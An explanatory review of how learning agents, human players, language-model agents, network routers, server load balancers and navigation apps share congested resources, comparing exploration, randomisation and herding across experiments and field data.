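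These starting values control how quickly a player commits. If a player begins with the main road and earns 10, its propensity for that road rises from 4 to 14 out of a total of 22, so the player picks it again with a probability of 64 per cent. With starting values ten times as large, the probability would be only 38 per cent. After 200 rounds the total is about 2,000, and a typical payoff can shift the probabilities by no more than about half a percentage point. All the simulated players began identical and diverged only through their own histories, so the fit shows that direct and contrary responders can arise without built-in types, although the real students may still have differed from the start.

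Falling within the range of twelve human sessions is also a fairly weak test. The simulated drivers made 5.17 road changes per round, close to the top of the human range and well above the human average of about 4.5. When Chmura and Pitz scaled the model up, it underestimated the size of the fluctuations in all four larger groups.

For the nine-player minority game, Chmura and Pitz found three combinations that passed the same test. The initial weight on the direct response is 40 per cent in one, 33 per cent in another and 17 per cent in the third, so the data barely constrain it. A more robust finding is that the model never fitted in either game when its only strategies were the two roads, because players had to be able to base their choice on the last result.

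These fits estimate starting propensities, which have no simple conversion to the temperatures used by Zheng and colleagues. The fits therefore do not show whether people explore more or less than the simulated agents that reached the optimum.

### Unequal resources and different preferences

Wang, Chen and Huang (2009, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compared how people and simulated agents divided themselves between two unequal resources. If one resource is three times as large as the other and each is shared equally among its users, three quarters of the people should choose the larger one. If everyone chose by flipping a coin, much of the larger resource would go unused.

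Classical agents with random strategies have the same difficulty, because a random strategy selects each resource about half the time. Wang, Chen and Huang gave their agents more varied preferences, so that some strongly favoured one resource and others the other. This model matched the human choices better than the standard one.

A simplified calculation illustrates why variety could help. Suppose one of eight situations comes up at random in each round, each agent has two strategies, and the larger resource always has room to spare. Agents then come to use whichever of their strategies selects the larger resource in more situations. With random strategies, about 60 per cent of agents choose it on average. If the strategies instead range evenly from never selecting it to always selecting it, this rises to 68 per cent. With eight strategies per agent, the figures are 75 and 93 per cent. Varied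 preferences and a wide choice of strategies thus allow a crowd to adapt to a more unequal split, but only up to some limit. Liang and Huang (2013) note in *Robustness of critical points in a complex adaptive system* that their group's earlier papers on this kind of game found a critical ratio of resources at which the system's behaviour changes.

The experimenters could assign preferences to the agents but not to people, so people's resemblance to agents with varied preferences does not prove that their variety caused an efficient allocation. The calculation also applies only to variety broad enough to match the resources. Variety would not help if three quarters of a population preferred the smaller resource.

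### Testing the simulated regimes on people

People in these experiments mostly do better than coin-flipping but worse than the optimum. Several of the simulated regimes could produce this result. The players might explore too much to sort, or so little that they get caught in inefficient patterns, or they might need more time. The softmax learners of Zheng and colleagues took about 800 rounds to settle in the example run, while the longest of these experiments lasted 200, so fluctuations that persist throughout an experiment don't rule out eventual sorting. *The minority game* reports that Duffy and Hopkins observed sorting in a market entry game, but only after many rounds and only when players could see each other's choices. A player who visibly commits to entering the market can deter others, but this doesn't work in the minority game, because the odd player out loses on either side and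 has no reason to give way.

Laboratory experiments are good at isolating the effect of information, because otherwise similar groups can play the same game while seeing different information on their screens. Researchers cannot directly set how much a person explores. They could come closer by having a computer replace a known share of people's choices with random ones and varying that share between groups. This could only add randomness, because the players would still explore on their own. The added randomness would make coordination worse if people already explored too much, but a little might improve it if they were stuck in inefficient habits. Higher stakes might reduce exploration, because a softmax agent departs from its preferred action less often when the payoffs are larger. Researchers would need to check that people respond to money in this way.

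## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers turn it into a player by describing the game in a prompt, adding the results of recent rounds and asking for a choice. They can ask it to explain its choices, as they can with the people in the laboratory experiments. They can also have it play against exact copies of itself and set how random its answers are, which they can't do with people.

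### How a language-model agent chooses

A Q-learner updates its table after every round. In the experiments below, the language model's parameters, called weights, stay fixed, so an agent has information about earlier rounds only if its prompt includes it. If the prompt covers only the last five rounds, a loss six rounds ago can't directly affect the agent's next choice.

In a softmax Q-learner, temperature sets how often the agent takes the action with the lower learned value, whereas in a language model it sets how often the next word is not the most likely one. Suppose an agent has just written that the bar has been quiet and that it will therefore go. At a temperature of 1, the chance that its final answer is "go" might then be 99.9 per cent, so it would stay at home once in 1,000 rounds. It would stay at home once in about 19,000 rounds at a temperature of 0.7, and in only 3 per cent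 of rounds at 2. Randomness can still change the choice earlier, by sending the reasoning in another direction, but its effect need not depend on payoffs. A softmax Q-learner explores more when its preferred action starts to yield lower payoffs, whereas a language model may reach the same conclusion with the same confidence every time. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that language-model agents struggle to randomise reliably without an additional mechanism.

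The written history takes the place of the Q-learner's state, and its form can matter as much as its content. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds, at a temperature of 1. Some groups received a full transcript of the game, including their own earlier reasoning, and others a compact summary of past rounds. In an average round, about 15 per cent of agents with transcripts were on the emptier route, compared with about 40 per cent of those with summaries. Coin-flipping would give 41 per cent. With transcripts, the number of agents on each route therefore differed from an even nine by more than six on average, so the volatility was at least 2.2, nearly nine times the coin-flip benchmark.

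Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with transcripts reacted mainly to the latest round, which would make them behave much like lose-and-switch agents with a high switching probability. The sampling temperature was the same in all groups, so choosing words at random did not prevent the herding.

### Three or four agents and one resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied the smallest groups. Their 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds each and produced records of 154 agents. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request a unit of a resource with a capacity of 1 or 2. Each agent knew the size of the group, the capacity, its own past results and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. It did not know that the others were language models. Most agents also had an assigned personality, such as cautious, optimistic, contrarian or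 inclined to expect trends to continue.

Mori and Johnson measured how often attendance exceeded capacity, which they call overload. Their benchmark is an agent that goes with probability C/N, so that average attendance equals capacity. For three agents and a capacity of 1, the probability is 1/3. There is no overload if nobody goes or exactly one agent does, so the overload rate is

1 − (2/3)³ − 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 7/27 = 25.9 per cent

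For four agents and a capacity of 2, each goes with probability ½, and overload requires three or four of them:

4 × (1/2)⁴ + (1/2)⁴ = 5/16 = 31.25 per cent

In four-agent groups with a capacity of 2, the smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of rounds. The larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5 per cent.

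The benchmark is demanding because Mori and Johnson gave the agents a different goal, which was to maximise their points. An agent earned a point if it went when there was no overload or stayed away when there was one. It lost a point if it went during an overload or stayed away while there was room.

The equilibrium for agents who randomise and care only about points follows from these rules. With four agents and a capacity of 2, an agent that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes. An agent that stays away wins only if all three go. If everyone goes with probability p, the two chances are equal when

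(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p = 0.65 and overload in 57 per cent of rounds. With three agents and a capacity of 1, the equilibrium is coin-flipping, with overload in 50 per cent.

| Group | Random choice matched to capacity | Random choice at the equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, capacity 2, smaller models | 31% | 57% | 54% |
| 4 agents, capacity 2, larger models | 31% | 57% | 73% |
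| 3 agents, capacity 1, all cautious | 26% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 agents, capacity 1, all contrarian | 26% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 agents, capacity 1, all trend-followers | 26% | 50% | 81% |
| 3 agents, capacity 1, all optimists | 26% | 50% | 89% |

The smaller models thus did about as well as self-interested agents that randomise, while the larger ones did worse by either standard. The cautious group's low overload rate does not prove that it used the resource well, since a group can also avoid overloads by never using the resource.

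### Three types of behaviour

Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents into three types with a clustering algorithm.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which the agent went | Rounds in which it went and there was an overload | Longest wait for a unit, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% | 35 |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% | 11 |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% | 74 |

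The aggressive agents went less often than the opportunistic ones and had the shortest waits. Three conservative agents never obtained a unit in 100 rounds.

These types resemble the goers and stayers among Q-learners, but they are weak evidence of sorting. Mori and Johnson set the algorithm to find three clusters, and an agent's assigned personality strongly influenced which cluster it fell into. Nearly three quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic, and 58 per cent of the cautious agents were conservative. The agents also did not divide in the right proportion. If a group of four had sorted, two agents would always go and two would never go, and there would be no overload.

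### Synchronised choices or too many requests?

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents reasoning in similar ways. If all agents see the same pattern in the same few attendance figures, they tend to go at the same time. Their choices become positively correlated, which raises the variance of attendance.

Correlation alone cannot explain the larger models' result. A round in these groups is overloaded when 3 or 4 agents go. If average attendance had equalled the capacity of 2, at most two thirds of rounds could have been overloaded, for example in a repeating sequence of 3, 3 and 0. An overload rate of 72.5 per cent requires an average attendance of at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, so the agents must have gone too often, whether or not their choices were correlated. Independent agents would produce the same overload rate if each went 74 per cent of the time, and the smaller models'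 rate if each went 64 per cent of the time. At 74 per cent, an agent would win 17 per cent of the rounds in which it went and 41 per cent of those in which it stayed away, so going this often would have been a mistake even for an agent that cared only about points.

Mori and Johnson also report a measure of diversity for the groups with a single personality, from which the typical size of the correlations can be calculated. This size is between 0.06 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 in a control group of coin-flippers, so these agents were no more synchronised than chance would make them. Similar reasoning may still have caused the overloads by making all the agents equally overoptimistic. If so, the remedy would be for each agent to go less often, whereas synchronised agents would need to choose more independently.

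The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson point out that personalities and methods of exploration may have differed between the two sets of runs. The overload rate of 72.5 per cent is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. In their experiments with four large models, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to the aggressive type. Since an overload involves at least three of the four agents, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But the 42 aggressive agents averaged only 21 per cent, so these 19 could have averaged at most 46 per cent, even if the other 23 had never taken part in an overload. If both figures describe the same runs, at least one of them is wrong.

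### Copies of a newer model

Chong and colleagues tested newer models in a larger group. Eleven agents played 100 rounds of the minority game, and each saw the last three winning sides and its own recent choices. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table converts the volatilities to the scale on which agents that choose by coin flip score 0.25.

| Pro agents among the 11 | Volatility | Volatility when each agent also sees a private random number |
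|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.65 | not tested |

The agents that used the smaller model chose sides as if by flipping coins, with correlations close to zero. In the group of 11 Pro agents, the average correlation was 0.16, so by the variance identity the variance per agent was ¼ × (1 + 10 × 0.16) = 0.65. These agents won 30 per cent of rounds, compared with 37 per cent for Flash-Lite agents playing among themselves and a maximum possible 45 per cent. The two sides of a minority game are interchangeable, so a general eagerness to go can't explain this result, as it can for Mori and Johnson's agents. The result is therefore better evidence than theirs that copies of a stronger model can crowd onto the same side.

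The experiment is small, with one to three runs of each kind and 50 analysed rounds per run. In a crowd of 101 agents, the same correlation would give a volatility of 4.25, or 17 times the benchmark.

A single agent using the stronger model, Pro, earned 0.11 points per round more than the others, although this difference was within the noise. When six agents used Pro, each earned 0.33 less. Chong and colleagues attribute the lower earnings to Pro agents following a common rule, so that a large enough group of them becomes the majority whichever side it chooses.

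### Does added randomness help?

In some runs, Mori and Johnson reversed each agent's final choice with probability 0.15, a method they call ε-greedy. This corresponds to an ε of 0.3 under the rule used earlier for Q-learners. In the other runs, they relied on a sampling temperature of 0.7 for randomness. They report that reversing choices kept behaviour more random than temperature did, but they give no separate overload rates, so their results do not show whether the added randomness reduced overload. The comparison is also imperfect because the GPT and Claude models in the ε-greedy runs used a temperature of 1 rather than 0.7.

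A calculation suggests that the effect of random reversals on overload depends on how often agents already go. Reversing each decision with probability 0.15 changes an agent's probability of going from p to 0.15 + 0.7p, which is closer to one half unless p is already one half. With four agents that always go and a capacity of 2, reversals reduce the share of overloaded rounds from 100 to 89 per cent. If three agents never go and the capacity is 1, the share rises from zero to 6 per cent.

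Chong and colleagues' private random numbers provide a more direct test, with mixed results. With the numbers, volatility fell clearly in the group with no Pro agents and in the group with six, though the result for six comes from a single run. It rose slightly in the group with three. The agents hardly used the numbers to choose a side at random. The simplest rule would be to choose side A if the number is below one half. Pro agents' choices matched this rule 58 per cent of the time and the other agents' choices 52 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance. The extra line in the prompt may have changed their reasoning in some other way.

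A larger bloc needs more randomness. Chong and colleagues modelled a large crowd mathematically, using tendencies they estimated from the experiment. In this model, Pro agents that make up 27 per cent of the population would have to replace 56 per cent of their choices with coin flips to stop losing as a group, and at 55 per cent of the population they would have to replace 86 per cent. A fixed exploration rate that suits a rare model is therefore too low for a common one.

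In simpler games, telling models to randomise has worked better than raising the temperature. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city or a colour, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Copies of the same model still agreed 27 per cent of the time on average, compared with 4 per cent for people. Setting the temperature to each model's maximum reduced agreement, but not to the human level. When the researchers instead asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to choose different targets without communicating, and temperature did not reliably make their choices differ either.

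### Twenty agents that talk

Identical agents can also become different through experience. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random positions on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move or stay, message nearby agents, and write a short memory for its own later use. The agents had no assigned goal and earned no points.

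Most agents went to the bar anyway. In all ten runs, the number inside rose to 12 and then settled slightly above that number, so the bar stayed a little too crowded. Agents inside stayed there in 42 per cent of steps when the bar was crowded and in 76 per cent when it was not. Those that had been inside longest were the least likely to leave.

Agents outside the bar stayed put in 81 per cent of steps when it was crowded and 39 per cent when it was not. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for room, but agents outside could not see whether the bar was crowded or exchange messages with agents inside. The difference may arise partly because most agents were walking towards the bar at the start, when it was empty, and those still outside later, when it was crowded, were mainly the ones inclined to wait.

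The agents' memories came to differ, and some agents took on distinct roles. One repeatedly left the crowded bar, saying that it wanted to make room for others. These differences did not bring attendance down to a comfortable level, perhaps because the agents also valued company. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. The experiment shows that copies can develop different behaviour from different memories, but it is a poor test of how efficiently they can share a resource when that is their aim.

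### Mixing models and prompts

In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, pairs of different models gave the same answer 8 per cent of the time when rewarded for differing, less than a third of the rate for copies of the same model. Giving the models human personas, with an age, an occupation and other traits, made copies behave more like people but did not help pairs of different models to differ. These games had many possible answers, but a minority game has only two, so models that reason differently can still choose the same side.

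In Chong and colleagues' experiment, replacing five of 11 Pro agents with Flash-Lite agents cut volatility from 0.65 to 0.40, and replacing all but one cut it to 0.22. But a uniform group of Flash-Lite agents had a volatility of 0.25, and with so few rounds the difference between 0.22 and 0.25 could easily be chance. The mixture helped by reducing the number of agents that acted alike, and there was no clear sign that the two models, which came from the same company, complemented each other.

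Using models from several companies might not help much more. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's decisions that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance of a single one. The scenarios did not reward the models for differing, so the correlation might be lower in a crowding game, but even a weak correlation does serious harm in a large crowd.

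There is less evidence on prompts. Mori and Johnson tested groups with mixed personalities but did not compare the overload rates of mixed and uniform groups. Results from the uniform groups show that a prompted personality can change how often agents go, which is useful if they otherwise go too often. A prompt that only makes agents differ from one another would help only if the resulting mixture produced demand that fit the capacity.

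A difference as small as a player number may be enough for copies of a capable model to choose different actions. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves and told them so. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than equilibrium play in nearly every type of game, while several smaller open models did almost as badly as possible when the players had to choose different actions. Two copies that choose independently between two actions with the same probabilities cannot differ more than half the time, so something must have distinguished the successful copies. They played as Player 1 and Player 2, and a model that expects its copy to reason in the same way could use those numbers to assign each player a different action. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test these two models in larger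 teams. Most of the open models they tested in larger teams fell below the equilibrium benchmark in congestion games.

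## Observations of computer networks and road traffic

Researchers designed the game in all the experiments described so far. On computer networks and roads, many separate decision-makers compete for real capacity, and operators have measured some of what happens when those decision-makers all favour the option that recently looked best. The decision-makers are often programs that react to measurements but do not learn from the results of their own choices, so these cases offer better evidence about crowding than about learning.

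### Traffic swings on the ARPANET

The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, passed packets of data between computers called nodes, and each node chose its own routes. From 1979, each node measured the average delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and reported any significant change to all the other nodes. Every node then sent its packets along the path with the lowest total delay.

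Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain why routing by measured delay worked well in light traffic but not in heavy traffic. On a quiet link, delay depends mainly on the link's length and speed, and a few more packets hardly change it. On a busy link, packets spend much of their time queueing, so the delay depends on how many nodes send traffic that way. The latest measurement is then a poor guide to what the delay will be after all the nodes have reacted to that measurement.

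Khanna and Zinky illustrate the problem with two regions and two identical links between them, A and B:

1. Most routes between the regions happen to use link A. Queues form there, and the reported delay is high.
2. All the nodes receive this report and recalculate their routes at almost the same time. Link B now looks better to nearly all of them.
3. The traffic moves to link B. Queues form there, while those on link A disappear.
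4. The next reports show a high delay on B and a low one on A, so the traffic moves back.

Half the capacity between the regions goes unused at any moment. The nodes act like lose-and-switch agents who nearly all switch after a loss.

The swings could be this large because the reported delay on a busy link could be 20 times that on a quiet one, and nothing limited how far it could jump from one report to the next. They were synchronised because every node recalculated its routes as soon as a report arrived.

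The nodes kept no record of how their own choices had turned out, so they did not learn as Q-learners do. They also did not need to explore for information, because they received reports about links they were not using. Their responses to the same report varied too little.

### How damping reduced the swings

In July 1987, a revised metric replaced the delay in these reports. The nodes still chose the path with the lowest total, but the new calculation weakened their response in three ways.

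- It averaged the latest estimate of a link's use with the previous average, giving each half the weight. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of zero would update its values in the same way. Averaging made the swings slower.
- It limited the cost of a standard link to between 30 and 90 units. A full link could therefore never appear worse than a detour over two additional idle links.
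- It allowed the cost to change by only a little more than 15 units per report, so a link needed about four reports to go from the lowest cost to the highest.

A small rise in a link's cost moves only some of its traffic, because nodes with an alternative path that is only slightly longer switch first, while others keep using the link unless its cost rises further. Khanna and Zinky calculated this effect with a model based on the ARPANET's layout and peak-hour traffic. On an average link with enough traffic to fill 75 per cent of its capacity, the old method would have driven away more than 90 per cent of the traffic, and the new one less than 30 per cent. The nodes' different positions in the network thus helped prevent herding, much as acquired preferences do among Q-learners.

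Position does not help when many routes have two equally short paths, because the slightest difference in cost can then move all of them at once. To make such ties rarer, the revised method let a link's cost rise by one unit more than it could fall. As costs went up and down, links with the same amount of traffic drifted to slightly different costs, without any random choices.

Having nodes recalculate at different times might also have helped, but it would have required extensive changes to the network. Packets carried only their destination, so each node on the way chose the next link. If nodes had inconsistent routes, they could pass a packet around in a loop.

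Khanna and Zinky compare measurements from peak hours before and after the change:

| | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in kilobits per second | 366 | 414 |
| Average round-trip delay, in milliseconds | 635 | 339 |
| Average number of links on the path taken | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Average number of links on the shortest possible path | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by almost half although traffic grew by 13 per cent, and the network dropped far fewer packets. But the shortest possible path, given in the last row of the table, also became shorter. Its length depends on the network's layout and on who communicates with whom, not on how nodes choose routes. If delay is proportional to this length, the shorter path alone would have reduced delay to about 519 milliseconds. The new method would then account for a further drop of about 35 per cent, or more after allowing for the heavier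 traffic.

These averages cover the whole network, so they do not directly show that traffic swung less between particular links. Khanna and Zinky infer this from the improved performance and from their model. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison has no control group, and the revision changed the averaging, the range of the routing metric and the speed of response at the same time.

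### Servers and outdated reports

A similar problem arises in choosing a server for a computing job. Dahlin describes a "herd effect" in systems with outdated information, where everyone sends requests to the machines that seem underused and quickly overloads them. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* analyses how to avoid this.

Suppose 100 servers can each complete one job per second on average, and 90 jobs arrive per second. The latest report shows five idle servers. If all new jobs go to these five, each receives 18 per second until the next report. With ten seconds between reports, each of the five receives about 180 jobs, while many of the other 95 run out of work.

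Under the alternative rule, each job goes to whichever of two randomly chosen servers has the shorter reported queue. A given server is one of the two for only 2 per cent of jobs, so even a server that appears idle receives at most 1.8 jobs per second, and its queue grows slowly. With four randomly chosen servers, the maximum would be 3.6. Choosing from fewer servers therefore limits how many jobs can herd to the same one.

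Mitzenmacher found that in heavily loaded systems, always choosing the shortest reported queue soon became worse than choosing at random as the reports got older. Choosing the better of two servers worked best over a wide range of delays, and purely random choice beat it only when the reports were very old. The mathematical analysis covers the limit of infinitely many servers, and simulations with 100 and with eight servers showed the same pattern.

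In *Balanced allocation*, Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026) simulated 1,000 servers running at 95 per cent of capacity. The table gives the average number of jobs at a server. When reports were very old, nearly five new jobs per server had arrived since they were made.

| Servers considered per job | Current reports | Very old reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 18.75 | 18.87 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.88 |
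| 3 | 2.40 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 7.42 |

The number of servers a job considers has a similar effect to an exploration setting, although random sampling is not strictly exploration because the jobs do not learn. A job that considers one server chooses at random, and a job that considers all of them fully exploits the reports. Throughout the table, considering more servers gives better results when the reports are current, but considering two works better than one, three or four when the reports are old. Too little randomness therefore does harm only when many jobs act on the same outdated information, as agents in the minority game do when they all see the last attendance.

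Jobs can also avoid herding if their information differs in age. In another of Mitzenmacher's simulations, some jobs saw recent reports and others saw older ones, but the average age was the same as before. All the rules then did much better, including the rule of always choosing the shortest reported queue. Jobs that arrived together often had different information and so chose different servers. Mitzenmacher suggests that giving some jobs very recent reports also helped.

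A job can finish sooner by departing from the rule of two choices. Mitzenmacher simulated a population in which most jobs followed the rule and the rest went to the server with the shortest reported queue. The reports were five time units old, with one unit being the average time a server needs for a job. When 1 per cent of jobs went to the shortest reported queue, they spent an average of 4.67 units in the system, compared with 4.96 for the others. At 5 per cent the advantage disappeared, and at 25 per cent these jobs took 7.16 units and the others 5.71. As in the minority game, the strategy helps only while few others use it.

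Operators have seen herding in practice. Mitzenmacher cites the developers of TranSend, a service that ran on a cluster of computers. They initially found "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" because their system updated its load information periodically. They solved this without randomness by having the system add each job it sent to the receiving server's last reported load, so that the server immediately looked busier. In simulations with old reports, a similar method did better than the rule of two choices, but it requires a central record of where every job has gone.

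### Random probes at YouTube

*Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes Prequal, a system Google uses to distribute requests among servers for YouTube and many other services. In its usual form, each program that sends requests also regularly checks how many requests a few random servers are handling and how long recent ones took. The program keeps up to 16 recent results, excludes servers with unusually many requests if it can, and sends its next request to the fastest of the rest. Because each program has results from a different random selection of servers, the programs are unlikely to all choose the same one.

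Prequal's probes provide information that a Q-learner could get only by exploring, and they do so without sending a user's request to a server that may be slow. The CLEAN method similarly lets agents evaluate alternatives without acting on them. Prequal estimates a server's speed from very recent requests, often those of the last few hundredths of a second, whereas a Q-learner builds up long-run values.

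Wydrowski and colleagues tested Prequal on a small share of live traffic to YouTube's homepage. The previous system had tried to equalise the servers' processor use. After the switch, the response times of the slowest requests fell by 40 to 50 per cent, and most errors disappeared. This is direct evidence from a working system, but it does not isolate the effect of random sampling, because Prequal also measures load differently. Its designers argue that equal processor use was the wrong goal, since some servers share their machines with other demanding programs and have less capacity to spare.

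They also varied the number of probes per request in a separate test system and found that more than one was enough to avoid a noticeable increase in the slowest response times. This result concerns how much fresh information the system needs, and does not show how often an agent that learns from its own requests should explore.

Measurements can also be misleading. A faulty server that immediately returns errors finishes its requests quickly and appears to have spare capacity, so it receives even more requests. Prequal has safeguards against this. More exploration would not necessarily help, because a quick failure would still look like a good result.

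### Route choice by sampling and imitation

Drivers could also combine random sampling with information from others. *Fast Convergence to Wardrop Equilibria by Adaptive Sampling Methods* (Fischer, Räcke and Vöcking, 2010) analyses such rules mathematically. In each round, every driver samples another route and compares its travel time with that of their current route. If the other route is faster, the driver switches with a probability that depends on how much time they would save.

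Drivers can sample routes by imitation, for example by picking another driver at random and considering that driver's route. Popular routes then come up often, which helps drivers find good routes quickly if the popular ones are good. But nobody can discover an unused route by imitation alone. If drivers sometimes pick a route at random instead, they will eventually try the unused ones.

The limited switching probability prevents overshooting. Suppose that two roads each take 10 minutes when empty and 30 when everyone uses them, with the time rising evenly in between. If 60 per cent of drivers take the first road, it takes 22 minutes and the other takes 18. If all the drivers on the slower road switched, the other road would take 30 minutes. Suppose instead that half of them consider switching, and that each of these does so with a probability equal to the fraction of travel time saved, here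 4/22. The first road's share of drivers then falls from 60 to 55 per cent, and to 52 and then 51 per cent in the next two rounds.

Fischer and colleagues proved bounds on how long a population of drivers takes to approach a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing routes. Their model assumes infinitely many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. The drivers compare current travel times and do not need to remember past ones, so the population approaches equilibrium without any driver learning long-run values. The equilibrium may be inefficient, as it is in Braess's paradox. Fischer and colleagues did not report a field test of the drivers' rules for choosing routes.

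### Navigation apps

Large numbers of drivers follow information about recent traffic through navigation apps. According to *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), apps repeatedly directed drivers in 2017 from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, which caused congestion there. This example shows that apps can crowd particular streets, but it does not show whether they make traffic worse overall, because a route that fills a side street may relieve a highway that many more people use.

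Traffic researcher Alexandre Bayen called the effect of mapping apps on whole traffic systems "an open problem" in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome in the 2024 study suggest that the effect depends on how many drivers use the apps. With more users, traffic concentrated on fewer roads, and the reductions in emissions shrank or became increases. The simulated cars followed the apps' recommendations and, unlike the simulated Q-learners on road networks, did not learn which routes to prefer.

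*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which Google changed such recommendations in ten large US cities. The researchers selected about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city. On alternate days, Google Maps penalised these segments more than usual when choosing routes, so it directed trips to other routes if they took about the same time. On the other days it used its normal method. The change affected fewer than 2 per cent of the observed trips.

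Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the selected segments. Across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, they rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent at peak times. A 2 per cent rise would shorten a half-hour trip by about 35 seconds, and a 0.35 per cent rise would shorten it by about 6 seconds. Arora and Kreidieh also estimate that fuel consumption fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent on the selected segments.

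This experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the ARPANET comparison because the researchers alternated between the two methods on consecutive days, so gradual changes in demand or in the road network would affect both about equally. It supports the idea that moving a few trips with good alternatives can reduce crowding, as the revised ARPANET costs were designed to do. But Google chose the segments and changed the recommendations centrally, and no driver had to explore. Drivers also used the app on both kinds of day, so the experiment does not show how traffic would differ without navigation apps.

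### Testing exploration directly

None of these field studies varied how often learning agents explored while holding demand fixed. A firm could try this with delivery vehicles that learn routes from their own trips, by changing their exploration rate over time. Switching every day, as Google did, would suit learners less well, because what they discovered on a day with much exploration would still affect their choices the next day. The firm would need to keep each rate for longer or compare separate groups of vehicles in similar cities. It would also need to keep the delay in traffic information constant, because in the server simulations the best amount of randomness depended on that delay.

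Operators may have little reason to run such tests, because they can often prevent crowding in other ways. They can charge more at busy times, keep jobs in a common queue until a server is free, or assign routes centrally. Governments can also restrict what an app recommends. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes a French decree of August 2022 that aims to keep apps from encouraging heavy use of secondary roads by through traffic. An operator's use of one of these methods is therefore not evidence that random exploration would have failed.
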